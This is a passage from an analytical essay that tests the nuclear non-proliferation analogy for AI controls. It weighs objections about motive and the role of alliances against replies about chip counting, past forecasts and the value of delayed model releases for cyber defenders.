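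Others doubt that governments have a strong enough motive. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) treats the existential fear of nuclear war as central to the history of nuclear controls. The Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* agrees that AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima, but calls it too simple to say that the bombings persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The history supports this objection, since the first plan for international control failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima and the NPT came more than twenty years later.

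Another objection, perhaps the most serious, is that restrictions on technology were only part of what kept most countries from building nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure because they needed American protection, and many other governments never wanted a bomb. A ransomware gang has no alliance to lose and a clear reason to want better tools. AI controls would therefore have to restrain far more people with much less help from diplomacy.

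### What supporters of restrictions reply

O'Keefe and other supporters of controls on computing power point out that only a few companies can make advanced chips and that governments can count the chips. Even a published model needs chips to run, so a group with few of them can run fewer copies and carry out fewer attacks. This is a good argument about attacks that require a lot of computing, but a single attempt can need very little. AISI put the cost of one at $1 to $46.

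Supporters can also point out that pessimists have been wrong before. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes US defense secretary Robert McNamara's early-1960s forecast that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Only two of the eight, China and Israel, had them by then. When McNamara made his forecast, few people would have predicted that a treaty and export rules could help keep the number so low.

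A third reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, while a government might reasonably restrict a technology because of a less likely but much worse one. The blogger oliviahelens argues along these lines in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, saying that the question is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. This is a fair criticism of relying on the median, though resilience would help in the worse outcomes too.

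The same disagreement divides people who work with open models. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, which hosts such models. He says defences that stop one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks that claim is overstated, because hospitals can't change their defences in a week, as a criminal group can change its methods.

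The best argument for restriction is that even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare, which is how AISI describes the gap between closed and open models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the company's restricted release gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before others had similar models. Its partners found thousands of flaws, which shows that the delay was useful. It also shows that restriction and resilience can work together, since the partners spent the time making software safer.

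How much a delay helps depends on how quickly people can use it. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now slows defenders more than finding them does. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the fixed version had reached users. An organisation that takes months to install updates would gain little from a delay of the same length.
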